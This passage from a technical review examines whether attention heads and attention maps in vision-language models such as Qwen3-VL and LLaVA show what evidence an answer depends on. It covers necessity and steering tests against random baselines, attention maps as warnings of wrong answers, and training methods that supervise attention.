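This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, which include those of both earlier papers. In each setting, they kept the 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B that gave the most attention to the right panel.

Two random halves of the same data produced sets with 96 to 99 heads in common. But changing only the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the tokens left 49. When Kadir and Sonntag chose visual retrieval heads by attention from the question's words, only two of the top 20 were also among the top 20 gaze heads. A researcher who reports a set of heads that attend to the evidence has therefore found one of several quite different sets.

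To measure necessity, Kadir and Sonntag gave the model a photograph and four possible labels, then masked the heads' attention to the image. They subtracted the same measurement on an unrelated photograph that showed none of the four options:

N = (drop in the right answer's probability on the matching photograph) − (drop on the unrelated photograph)

In one run with the most necessary set, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on matching photographs and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on unrelated ones. The score is therefore 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125. The next table gives the scores from the main run and the steering scores, which the following part explains.

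| Question | Attention read from | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 | 0.159 |
| Ordinal | Question's words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 | 0.169 |
| Ordinal | Answer's tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| Referring | Last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 | −0.132 |
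| Referring | Question's words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| Referring | Answer's tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.102 |

For comparison, Kadir and Sonntag built layer-matched random sets, with as many heads in each layer as the set under test but none of the same heads. These averaged within 0.004 of zero on necessity. All four sets found from the question's words beat all 20 of their random sets. None of the four last-token sets did, including the gaze heads' own setting.

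The result was firmest for the two sets of heads found from the words of a referring question. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with 250 random sets, and the two scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average. Masking the image attention of 400 random heads scored only 0.025, so disabling just any large part of the model did not have the same effect. The 100 heads that attended most to the image scored −0.002, so the model could do without the heads that produced its brightest attention maps.

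Masking the heads at only some tokens helps to explain the difference. When Kadir and Sonntag stopped the best set of heads from reading the image at the question, the answer options and the surrounding formatting tokens, the score was 0.140, as high as when they masked the set everywhere. When they masked it only at the last prompt token, the score was 0.000. This model seems to have already moved the image information it needs into the text by the time it reaches the last token. In older models, Kim and colleagues found that the last token did receive image information, so the route may vary between models.

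Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the answers depended on a particular region. They put four photographs in a grid and asked a question that could be answered from only one of them. They then hid either that photograph or another of equal size from the heads, and compared the probabilities of the right answer. Greying out the relevant photograph lowered the probability by 0.716 more than greying out another one. Hiding it only from the best sets of heads gave differences of 0.381 and 0.333, about half as much. The sets found from the answer's tokens gave differences of 0.181 to 0.268, while the last-token sets gave at most 0.007. This is better evidence than masking the whole image, because it shows that the answers depended on what these heads read from the correct region.

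### A steering score and its random baseline

Kadir and Sonntag's steering test also uses a grid of four photographs, with each answer option naming one of them. Suppose the answer under test is "train". The model gives "train" a probability of 0.70 when the researchers steer the heads to the train, and 0.55 when they steer them to a bus in another cell. The steering score is

0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15

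If the model favours "train" wherever the heads attend, this raises both numbers and cancels out. The score therefore measures the effect of where the heads attend. But it doesn't show that the chosen heads are special, because forcing any 100 heads to attend to the train might have the same effect.

The heads found from the words of referring questions about photographs scored 0.148. Their 20 layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147, and eight of them scored at least as high as the chosen heads. Across all the settings, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the chosen heads with only one random set can mislead. A researcher would conclude that the chosen heads had special control over the answer if that random set scored −0.10, and the opposite if it scored 0.40.

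The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, the chance of so high a rank for a set that is no different from random is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

For the real set above, *p* is 9/21, or 0.43. With a single random set, *p* can't fall below 0.5, even if the chosen heads beat it easily. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. Testing twelve settings takes at least 239, because correcting for the chance of a lucky result multiplies the smallest possible *p*, 1/240, by twelve, which gives 0.05. This is why Kadir and Sonntag used 250 for their two most important necessity results.

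No set of heads steered the model significantly better than the random sets it was compared with (*p* between 0.14 and 1.0). Neither the heads' layers nor their amount of image attention explained which random sets steered well. Two last-token sets pushed the model away from the region they attended to.

These results weaken the case that gaze heads have special control over what a model describes, but they don't overturn the 83.1% result. In that experiment the model described comic panels in its own words, while here it chose between letters for a grid of photographs. Kadir and Sonntag also note that the gaze experiment used only one random set. In their own set of 11 pointing tasks, the top 20 gaze heads scored 0.139 and one layer-matched random set scored 0.102. The gaze heads had a larger effect, but the random heads achieved 73% of it.

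Matching by layer is becoming more common. *Look at Where You Think* (2026), for instance, compares its chosen heads in Qwen3.5-4B with random heads from the same layers. Kadir and Sonntag recommend also matching random sets on image attention, trying several set sizes, and including heads chosen to cause general damage. They also advise checking whether the model can answer without the image. On one task built from the MathVista benchmark, the model scored 85.0% with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. Such a task can't show whether the model needs any head to read the image.

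### Weaker steering and other models

All of these steering scores were measured at β = 10,000, the default in the gaze heads code. In a small trial with β = 3, the two sets of heads found from referring questions scored 0.869 and 0.789, while the best of their random sets scored 0.029 and 0.347, respectively. The gaze heads found from comics also scored higher than all of their random sets, but those found from photographs did not. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with only five random sets, so *p* could not fall below 1/6. They think the result suggests that weaker steering may separate the chosen heads from random ones.

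Some of the gap between the chosen and random heads may arise because steering barely changed the random heads' attention. Under the steering formula, β = 3 raises a head's attention to the region from 0.02 to about 0.31, but from 0.002 to only about 0.04. The chosen heads had three to six times the image attention of the random ones, so weak steering changes their attention much more. Testing random sets matched on image attention would help to settle this.

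Gandikota and Bau also tried weaker steering. At a strength of 10, steering the gaze heads redirected 79.8% of answers and steering random heads redirected 13.8%, about the same as at full strength. At a strength of 1, the figures fell to 33.2% and 4.5%.

The necessity result held up fairly well in other models, though its size varied. Heads found from the words of referring questions scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and beat all 20 random sets in both. In five more models tested on other benchmarks, every set found from the words of the question or the answer beat its random set, but each was compared with only one.

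The finding that models don't need last-token heads is less general. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the last-token set for referring questions scored 0.024 and beat all 20 random sets. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gaze-style set scored 0.223, as high as the sets found in other ways. An auditor can't assume that a method that finds necessary heads in one model will work in another.

### Locating an object and answering about it

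The attention heads that help a model locate an object may not be the ones it uses to answer a question about that object. Two studies tested this with causal mediation, which measures how much information a single head can restore.

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used 50 photographs and edited copies in which software had painted over one object. They ran the model on an edited copy but replaced the activations of one head with those from the original photograph. The mediation fraction is

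MF = (P_edited − P_patched) / (P_edited − P_original)

where P is perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. For example, if perplexity is 10 on the edited image, 4 on the original and 7 after the replacement, the head closes half of the gap and its mediation fraction is 0.5.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues ranked heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 by how well they restored the object's box, and again by how well they restored the answer to whether the object was present. The top ten heads in each ranking overlapped by two in the LLaVA models and by one in InternVL3.5. The top 50 overlapped by 15 to 20. Yet disabling the heads for recognizing an object also seriously damaged localization. They infer that the models identify an object before they work out where it ends.

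Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, made the same comparison for spatial relations, such as whether a mug is to the left of a plate. Only two or three of the top ten heads for locating an object were also among the top ten for judging a relation. They also replaced the visual tokens that covered one of the objects with an average token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, localization accuracy for that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but relation accuracy only fell from 96.1% to 94.8%. When they also replaced the ring of tokens around the object, relation accuracy fell to 89.7%.

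The model therefore didn't need an exact box to judge the relation, but it may still have needed the object's rough location. Neighbouring tokens may hold information about the object, and a patch of identical average tokens may itself reveal where the object was. The LLaVA results add little, because LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 24.8% of the four-way relation questions correctly even with nothing removed, about the same as guessing.

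These small overlaps do not necessarily contradict Park and colleagues' finding that heads chosen for writing boxes also matter for answering questions, because mediation tests one head at a time, while Park and colleagues disabled 20 together. Liu and colleagues also found that disabling the main localization heads hurt relation judgments. The tasks seem to share some earlier steps and then use largely different heads. An attention map taken while the model writes a box may therefore miss heads that matter when it answers a question, even if both concern the same object.

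### From a necessary set to one map on one image

Suppose a model answers "train", and an auditor sees that its attention, averaged over a set of heads that passed a necessity test, peaks on the locomotive. The test result makes it more likely that this attention map is relevant to the answer, at least for questions and images like those tested, but it doesn't establish that this answer depended on the locomotive.

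One reason is that necessity scores are averages. Masking Kadir and Sonntag's best set of heads lowered the right answer's probability by 0.112 on average. That could mean the heads were almost indispensable for about 11% of the photographs and irrelevant for the rest, or slightly useful for all of them. The auditor's image could therefore be one where the heads made no difference.

The result also applies only to the whole set of heads. When Kadir and Sonntag masked random groups of 9 to 29 heads, drawn from those that two question-word settings shared, they found no detectable effect. An auditor therefore can't apply the set's score to a map from a single head. Averaging the maps of all 100 heads doesn't solve this, because the average weights heads by how much attention they give, not by how much they contribute.

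The map may also leave out evidence. After masking, the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.883, so other heads must have supplied enough information for most of the photographs. For example, a set of heads that attends to the locomotive could be necessary while information about the rails affects the answer through different heads.

To learn about this answer, the auditor would have to intervene on this image. The auditor could hide the locomotive's tokens from the heads, then hide an equally large region elsewhere for comparison, to test whether the heads' access to the locomotive's location mattered. Repeating this with many random sets of heads would show whether these heads mattered more than others. A clear fall in the probability of "train" would be good evidence that the answer depended on information the heads took from the locomotive's tokens, though those tokens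 might also carry information about the rails. If the probability didn't fall, the model might still have used the locomotive through other heads.

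## Whether attention maps warn of wrong or ungrounded answers

Intervening on every image would be slow for a model that gives thousands of answers a day. Auditors could work much faster by looking at the attention map and trusting the answer if the map is sharp or marks the right object. This works only if the maps look different when the answer is wrong or when the model would have given the same answer regardless of the image.

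### Sharp maps and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention over all heads and all tokens of the answer, then measured how scattered it was. One measure is the entropy

H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

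where mₛ is the share of the attention on patch *s*. Attention on a single patch gives 0, and attention spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches gives 6.4. The other measure counts the separate areas that remain when only the most attended patches are kept.

Across 3,090 questions about object presence, counting, spatial relations and open-ended reasoning, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of areas. Both 95% confidence intervals lie within 0.05 of zero, so the study had enough data to detect even a weak linear relationship.

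The study also reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

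The table gives AUROC on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. A hidden state is a layer's vector for a token, and the probe uses it to predict whether the answer is correct.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
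| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Mixing different kinds of question could have hidden a real relationship between attention sharpness and correctness, but sharpness was also useless for predicting wrong answers on POPE alone, where every question has the same form. In about 15% of 100 sampled failures, LLaVA-1.5 attended tightly to the right object and still answered wrongly. In about 22% of correct answers, its attention was scattered, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy.

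The maps contain some information about whether an answer is correct. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network on LLaVA-1.5's full maps from all 32 layers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. A simpler classifier, trained on 11 summary features from all three models, got only 52% to 55% of its predictions right. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to see in a heatmap what the larger network detected.

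The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 suggests that hidden states are a better source of warnings, but the size of the gap depends on the layer, the model and the task. A linear probe on LLaVA-1.5's last layer reached only 0.620, worse than the attention network. The best-layer probes for LLaVA-1.5 fell to 0.745 and 0.721 on two broader question-answering benchmarks. On the same benchmarks, the probability PaliGemma assigned to its own answer predicted correctness better than the probe did (0.892 against 0.795, and 0.859 against 0.806). A probe also needs labelled answers for training and does not mark any evidence for its warning.

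*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported the same conclusions a month later, but it is not independent confirmation, because the two papers share a first author, a code repository, the three models, the 3,090 questions and the correlations to three decimal places. They also disagree in places. For PaliGemma's probe on a set of 90 open-ended questions, the May paper gives 0.834 and the June paper 0.738.

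The models may still use what they attend to. Masking the 30% most attended patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The papers give no figure for masking the same number of other patches, so part of the drop may come from losing any 30% of the image. Still, the result fits the evidence that models need some of the attention heads that take information from the image.

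The researchers' explanation is that LLaVA-1.5's attention sharpens in an early layer and then barely changes, so the map is out of date by the time the answer is determined. This can't be the whole explanation, because PaliGemma's attention doesn't follow this pattern, yet its sharpness is just as uninformative.

More simply, the model may find the right region and then misread it. Asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma attended sharply to the dog and answered "no", although the dog had a red collar. A reviewer would hope to see attention on the dog, so the map could not have warned of the error. The answer's probability of only 54.6% was a better hint in this case, but probability can mislead too. LLaVA-1.5 attended to three separate areas in a picture of three baseball players, then answered "four" with a probability of 92%.

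### Attention on the right region

Where attention falls is more informative than how sharp it is. *Look at Where You Think* measured the share of image attention that selected localization heads placed on an annotated evidence region. It tested six models that answer without reasoning first, each on up to three datasets, for a total of 12 settings. In all 12, the share was 4 to 11 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in nine.

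In one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, five heads put 22.1% of their image attention on the evidence when the answer was correct and 11.0% when it was wrong, as measured on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. Accuracy was 63.4% in the quarter of questions where this share was lowest and 90.7% in the quarter where it was highest. Object size may explain some of this difference, because a larger box around the evidence receives more attention even if the model attends evenly to the whole image.

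For Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons before it answers, the researchers corrected for size with enrichment, a measure that equals 1 when attention is spread evenly. Enrichment measured at the end of the question predicted correctness on V\* with an AUROC of 0.66. It was above 1 for 80% of the 162 correct answers and 55% of the 29 wrong ones.

An auditor who flagged every answer with an enrichment of 1 or less would flag about 32 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. The auditor would miss more than half of the errors, and about seven in ten flags would be false alarms.

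This measure probably partly reflects how difficult the question is. Qwen3.5-4B computes its attention at the end of the question, before it starts to reason, so a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question have the same enrichment. The researchers also tracked attention during reasoning in one correct and one incorrect attempt at each of 110 questions, comparing attention on the evidence with attention on an equally large background area. The evidence's share of this combined attention fell from 0.71 at the start of reasoning to 0.61 at the end, in both correct and incorrect attempts.

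These results don't contradict the near-zero correlations for sharpness, because a sharp map can still mark the wrong object. Averaging over heads also hides the few that track the evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, so if one head's share of attention on the evidence rose by 11 points and the others stayed the same, the layer's average would rise by only about a third of a point. Mann and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with the heads that contributed most directly to the answer. Attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness, but the researchers had not chosen these heads for their ability to locate objects.

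Placement is also harder to use as a warning, because scoring it requires knowing where the evidence is. Researchers can use annotated boxes, but an auditor of a deployed model usually has only the image, the question and the answer. Many questions also have no region to mark. If the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is "no", the evidence is the absence of a dog from the whole image.

### Evidence that a model encodes but does not use

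A model can attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention on annotated evidence with attention on the rest of the image in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. The deeper layers attended more to the evidence even when the answer was wrong. The paper's AUROC values of 0.79 to 0.85 measure how well attention picks out the annotated patches, so they can't be compared with the figures for predicting correctness.

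The researchers then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points across eight models, mostly on tasks that involve reading text. The attention maps for the LLaVA and InternVL models came from Qwen2.5-VL, so the largest gain, in a LLaVA model, doesn't show that this model had found the evidence itself. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, apparently because they had attended to useful regions without making full use of them.

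One reason may be that prior knowledge overrides the image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details in pictures of flags, car logos and three-legged animals, but still answered according to how these things normally look.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this conflict in ten VLMs. They used 493 images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and 727 in which the usual sizes of two objects were reversed. The models favoured the colour in the image over the usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

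To find out whether the failures began with poor perception, the researchers measured how far a model's hidden states for the blue banana differed from those for a yellow one. The average difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue". The difference between the two kinds of answer was not significant in six of the ten models, and in three of the other four, the hidden states differed more when the model wrongly answered "yellow". Across 3,451 answers from seven models, this measure predicted whether the model would follow the image with an AUROC of only 0.528.

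The evidence therefore seems to reach the language model in both cases, though Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may respond to other features that accompany the colour. Their account of what happens next is less well supported. Across seven models, the success rate correlated strongly (0.847) with the gap between the final scores for the two colours. But a strong correlation is to be expected, because they counted a success whenever the image's colour had the higher final score.

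They also replaced the hidden states of all tokens at one layer with those from the ordinary image. This changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the unusual colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens had most of this effect, while replacing only the text tokens had almost none, so the colour information evidently travels through the image tokens. But the new hidden states came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that processed the image correctly would also answer "yellow". The experiment therefore doesn't explain why a model answers "yellow" when the banana is blue.

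An attention map would be little help in catching these errors. The banana covers the same patches whether the model answers "blue" or "yellow", so a map that highlights the banana could accompany either answer.

### Answers that survive damage to the image

Models can also answer correctly out of habit, which is harder to catch because the answer is right. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers by damaging images and checking whether the answers changed. Without any image, seven open VLMs scored 50% to 57% on POPE, close to guessing, so they do use the images. With 75% of each image blacked out, they still scored 76% to 81%, down from 94% to 98% on intact images.

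Deleting visual tokens did even less harm. Removing a random 75% of them lowered the scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%, while blacking out 75% of the image lowered each model's score by 18 percentage points. One likely reason is that the encoder had already spread information between patches.

The researchers then took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and altered only the part of the image containing the object each question asked about. They blacked out either the object's exact shape or the whole box around it. In a separate test, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

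| Model | Intact image | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | Not reported |

The outline results are the weakest evidence, because a dog-shaped black patch is a fair reason to say there is a dog. Blacking out the box removes the shape, but a model may still guess what is behind it. Replacing the object is the clearest test, since the image then shows something else in its place. The models still said "yes" in 27% to 63% of these cases. Some of these answers could be right if another example of the object remained in the image, but the surroundings probably explain many of them. SpurLens, described earlier,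 also found that surroundings could lead a model to report an object whose tokens were missing.

When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as an answer option, no model chose it more than 11% of the time even without an image, or more than 9% of the time with three quarters of the image black. But with heavy noise, two models chose "unknown" for about 80% of the images.

The probabilities revealed more than the answers did. The researchers computed the margin

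Δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

and found that it fell whenever they damaged the object, even though many answers stayed the same. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.98 to 0.60 and "no" takes the rest, the margin falls from 3.9 to 0.4 but the answer is still "yes". The object had contributed to such an answer without being necessary for it.

Lan and colleagues did not record attention, so their results don't show where the models attended when they gave these answers. But a model that attends to a chair in a dining room might still say "yes" to "Is there a chair?" if the chair were removed. A model shown an ordinary yellow banana will answer "yellow" whether it reads the colour from the image or recalls it from its training text. Its attention can fall on the banana in either case, and both the answer and the attention map will look right. An auditor could tell the two cases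 apart by changing the banana's colour in the image.

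## Training attention to fall on the evidence

Ordinary training does not specify where a VLM should look, and the model's attention is only loosely related to whether its answers are right. Developers can change this with grounding supervision, which rewards a model for marking, attending to or depending on an evidence region. The most direct version penalizes the model when its attention falls outside a region that annotators consider relevant. This usually improves the attention maps and often the answers. But a model can learn to attend to the right region without its answers depending on that region any more than before.

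### HINT and the random cues

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju and colleagues (2019) wanted models "not just to look at but rather rely on" the parts of an image that people had found relevant. Many models of the time answered questions from the wording alone, for example by saying "yellow" whenever a question mentioned a banana. HINT trains a model so that a gradient-based map of how sensitive its output is to each image region agrees with a map of where people looked. A gradient is a closer measure of reliance than an attention weight is.

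HINT used human attention maps for 6% of the training data. It outperformed the best previous methods on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose common answers differ between the training and test questions, so guessing from the wording fails. *Taking a HINT* also shows example images where training moved the model's map to more appropriate regions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, then replaced the human cues with random ones, and accuracy improved by a similar amount. They concluded that the gains came from regularization: the penalty added during training kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. Suppose "yellow" is the answer to 90% of the training questions about bananas but few of the test questions. Any penalty that stops the model from becoming too confident in "yellow" will raise its test score, even if it directs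 the model to the wrong part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues built a simpler penalty that needs no human annotations, and it came close to the best results on the second version of VQA-CP.

An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better grounding unless the researchers also train with wrong regions and the improvement disappears.

The early experiments may also have understated the benefit of correct cues. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that researchers trained and tested models on the assumption that the relevant information was present in the visual input. In large datasets, the features for a region often did not match what the region showed. Training a model to rely on the region containing a banana does not help if the features there don't identify a banana. When Reich and Schultz corrected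 the evaluation conditions, grounding methods were much more effective. Regularization could still explain the improvement, and only a comparison with random cues under the same conditions would rule that out.

### KLAL

Researchers working on VLMs mostly supervise the attention weights themselves. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, compare the model's attention with a target map P, which puts most of its weight on the relevant patches. Write Q⁽ˡ⁾ for the attention of the last answer token in layer *l*, averaged over heads and rescaled to add up to 1 over the image. Their loss, KLAL, is the average over all *L* layers of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

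KLAL = (1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ Pᵢ log (Pᵢ / Qᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The loss is zero when every layer's average attention matches the target. Training adds this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next token. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percent.

| Task | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on answers and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count where two lines cross | 47.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 |
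| Say whether a line joins two nodes | 49.6 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Give the coordinates of a red grid cell | 6.1 | 28.6 | 44.9 |
| Point to an object in a photograph | 16.8 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Draw a box around a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.1 | 90.7 | 91.5 |

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki regard these results as clear evidence that better attention contributes to better answers. Attention did change in the line-crossing task, where the patches containing crossings received less attention than the average patch until the researchers added KLAL. But they did not train a model on wrong targets for comparison. The target maps also show where each crossing is, while the answers give only the number of crossings. This extra information could help the model learn to detect crossings, whether or not its final answer depends on the supervised attention.

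### EASE and its tests of reliance

*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supervises attention during reinforcement learning, in which a model samples several responses to each question and training favours the successful ones. Its method, EASE, averages the response tokens' attention over all heads in a layer two thirds of the way through the language model and, for correct responses only, pushes that average towards the annotated evidence.

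EASE uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from KLAL, so the two losses penalize errors differently. Suppose a question needs two pieces of evidence, and the target attention is 0.49 on each piece and 0.02 on the background. If a model puts 0.98 on the first piece, 0.01 on the second and 0.01 on the background, its loss is 1.58 in KLAL's direction and 0.63 in EASE's. EASE mainly penalizes attention outside the evidence, so it penalizes a model less than KLAL does for overlooking one of the pieces.

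On Qwen3-VL-4B, EASE averaged 78.8% accuracy over eleven benchmarks, compared with 75.7% for DAPO, which rewards only correct answers. Hu and colleagues also tested whether the gain depended on where the target boxes were, a check that the HINT results call for. On three of the benchmarks, DAPO averaged 79.6% and EASE 81.8%. Accuracy fell to 76.2% when they moved the boxes to random places and to 76.3% when the boxes avoided the evidence. Regularization alone would not explain these drops. Correct boxes didn't help when the loss was applied to wrong responses as well as correct ones, which gave 78.4%.

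The drop with random boxes suggests that misdirecting the supervised attention harms the answers. But a model can't predict where a random box will be, and training it on an impossible task may damage it in other ways. Two tests on 1,000 new examples after training give more direct evidence. In the first, the researchers masked either the evidence in the image or another region of the same size and shape. In the second, they left the image intact and, in the supervised layer, suppressed either the response's attention to the evidence or an equal amount of its attention to other patches. The table gives accuracy in percent.

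| Test | Training | No intervention | Evidence removed | Other region removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the image | DAPO | 79.0 | 19.6 | 73.4 | 53.8 |
| Mask the image | EASE | 82.3 | 10.9 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Suppress attention | DAPO | 79.0 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| Suppress attention | EASE | 82.3 | 74.4 | 80.5 | 6.1 |

With the evidence masked, the DAPO model still did better than it did from the question alone (12.8%), perhaps because it used the surrounding parts of the image. The EASE model did no better than it did from the question alone. The second test is more directly about the pointer, and the difference there was more than twice as large, so the trained model seems to depend more on the attention that EASE supervised. But suppressing that attention reduced performance far less than masking the image did, so most of the information about the evidence must reach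 the answer in other ways. Hu and colleagues make the same point, and do not treat the supervised layer as a complete account of how the model uses the image.

The boxes also reflect a human idea of evidence. An AI model listed the smallest set of things a person would inspect to verify the answer, and other models marked them with boxes. Three students checked 1,000 examples and judged 95.3% of the boxes valid. The boxes are therefore good targets for plausibility, but they may leave out other information that a model could properly use.

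Two other groups found less benefit from EASE when they compared it with their own methods. In *Look at Where You Think*, Qwen3.5-4B scored 73.6% after EASE, the same as after DAPO and slightly below its score before training. Berger and colleagues found that EASE beat DAPO by 2.5 points on natural images, close to the original gain. Across all 25 of their benchmarks, though, the EASE model averaged 62.9, compared with 63.5 for a model they trained without any attention reward. Both groups used different training data from the original study, so the benefit may depend on the data.

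### A token that looks first

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) adds a special token before the model's reasoning and trains that token to attend to the evidence. If *s* is the share of its attention that falls on the annotated boxes, the loss is

−0.8 log s − 0.2 log (1 − s)

The loss is lowest at *s* = 0.8, where it is 0.50. It is 1.33 at *s* = 0.2 and 0.64 at *s* = 0.95, so it discourages the token from attending only to the evidence. The loss is applied in the last four attention layers.

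On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the special token and its loss raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 48.6 to 49.2. A second stage, which hides the evidence during training to find the words that depend on it, added 2.1 points. The first gain is small and doesn't show whether the later reasoning uses the special token. A model could learn to direct that token's attention to the evidence but still get its information from elsewhere.

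*Faithful-MR1* reports a similar gap in the model's written reasoning. Another AI model checked which relevant facts each response stated and whether the response then used them. After both stages, the model stated fewer of the facts correctly (61.3%, down from 65.2%) but used more of the ones it stated (66.7%, up from 63.3%). Its accuracy on these problems rose from 26.5% to 45.1%. The figures for stated and used facts measure how consistent the text is, not what caused the answer.

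### Which heads to supervise

KLAL and EASE average over all the heads in a layer, although only some heads may matter to the answer. Localization-Head Alignment (LHA), the method in *Look at Where You Think*, supervises ten heads in Qwen3.5-4B at particular words of its reasoning. The researchers chose both the heads and the words after studying how the model handles small details before LHA training. They used 1,396 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks V\*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench. A 4K image produces about 8,100 visual tokens, and the evidence may cover only a few of them.

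The researchers first checked whether the vision encoder loses these details. On 524 questions, they let the encoder process the whole image, then gave the language model only the visual tokens inside the evidence boxes. It answered 60.7% correctly, compared with 60.1% when it received every token and 38.0% when it received tokens from an equal area elsewhere in the image. The details evidently survive the encoder, and the researchers conclude that the model struggles to select the right tokens.

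The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. Removing thousands of distracting tokens raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, much less than expected if selection were the main problem. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on TreeBench but fell by 6.3 points on V\*, where the model seems to need some of the context outside the box. Keeping only the evidence tokens raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by 16.8 points on artificial scenes. Selection may therefore be a serious problem for some models and questions and a minor one for others.

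To find heads that do the selecting, the researchers scored all 128 heads that can attend directly to the image. On 96 questions with annotated boxes, they compared each head's attention inside the evidence box with its attention inside two other boxes of equal size:

score = log (share in the evidence box) − log (average share in the other boxes)

The first ranking of the heads did not take into account whether the model answered correctly. A second ranking, on V\*, had a similar order, and six of the top eight heads were the same.

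Setting the output of the top four heads to zero lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%. Disabling four random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 73.5%, which leaves a gap of 13.2 points between the two conditions. Part of that gap may come from general disruption, since 327 responses reached the length limit before finishing when the top four heads were disabled, compared with 24 for the random heads. These responses may have run long because the model continued its search after losing the ability to locate the evidence, or because it could no longer finish its reasoning.

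A smaller test avoids this problem by making the model choose an answer without reasoning first. On 95 questions from V\*, disabling eight high-scoring heads lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while disabling random heads from the same layers had no effect. Together the two tests are good evidence that the untrained model needs these heads. However, some of the loss could come from removing information the heads take from the text, as in other tests that set a head's whole output to zero.

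### Where the loss applies

Much of Qwen3.5-4B's attention to the image occurs while it reasons. When it writes "the kite is blue", the localization heads attend to the kite just before the model produces the word "kite". The researchers call words like this fact tokens, which include the names of annotated objects and stated counts. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so LHA supervises the attention at that earlier position.

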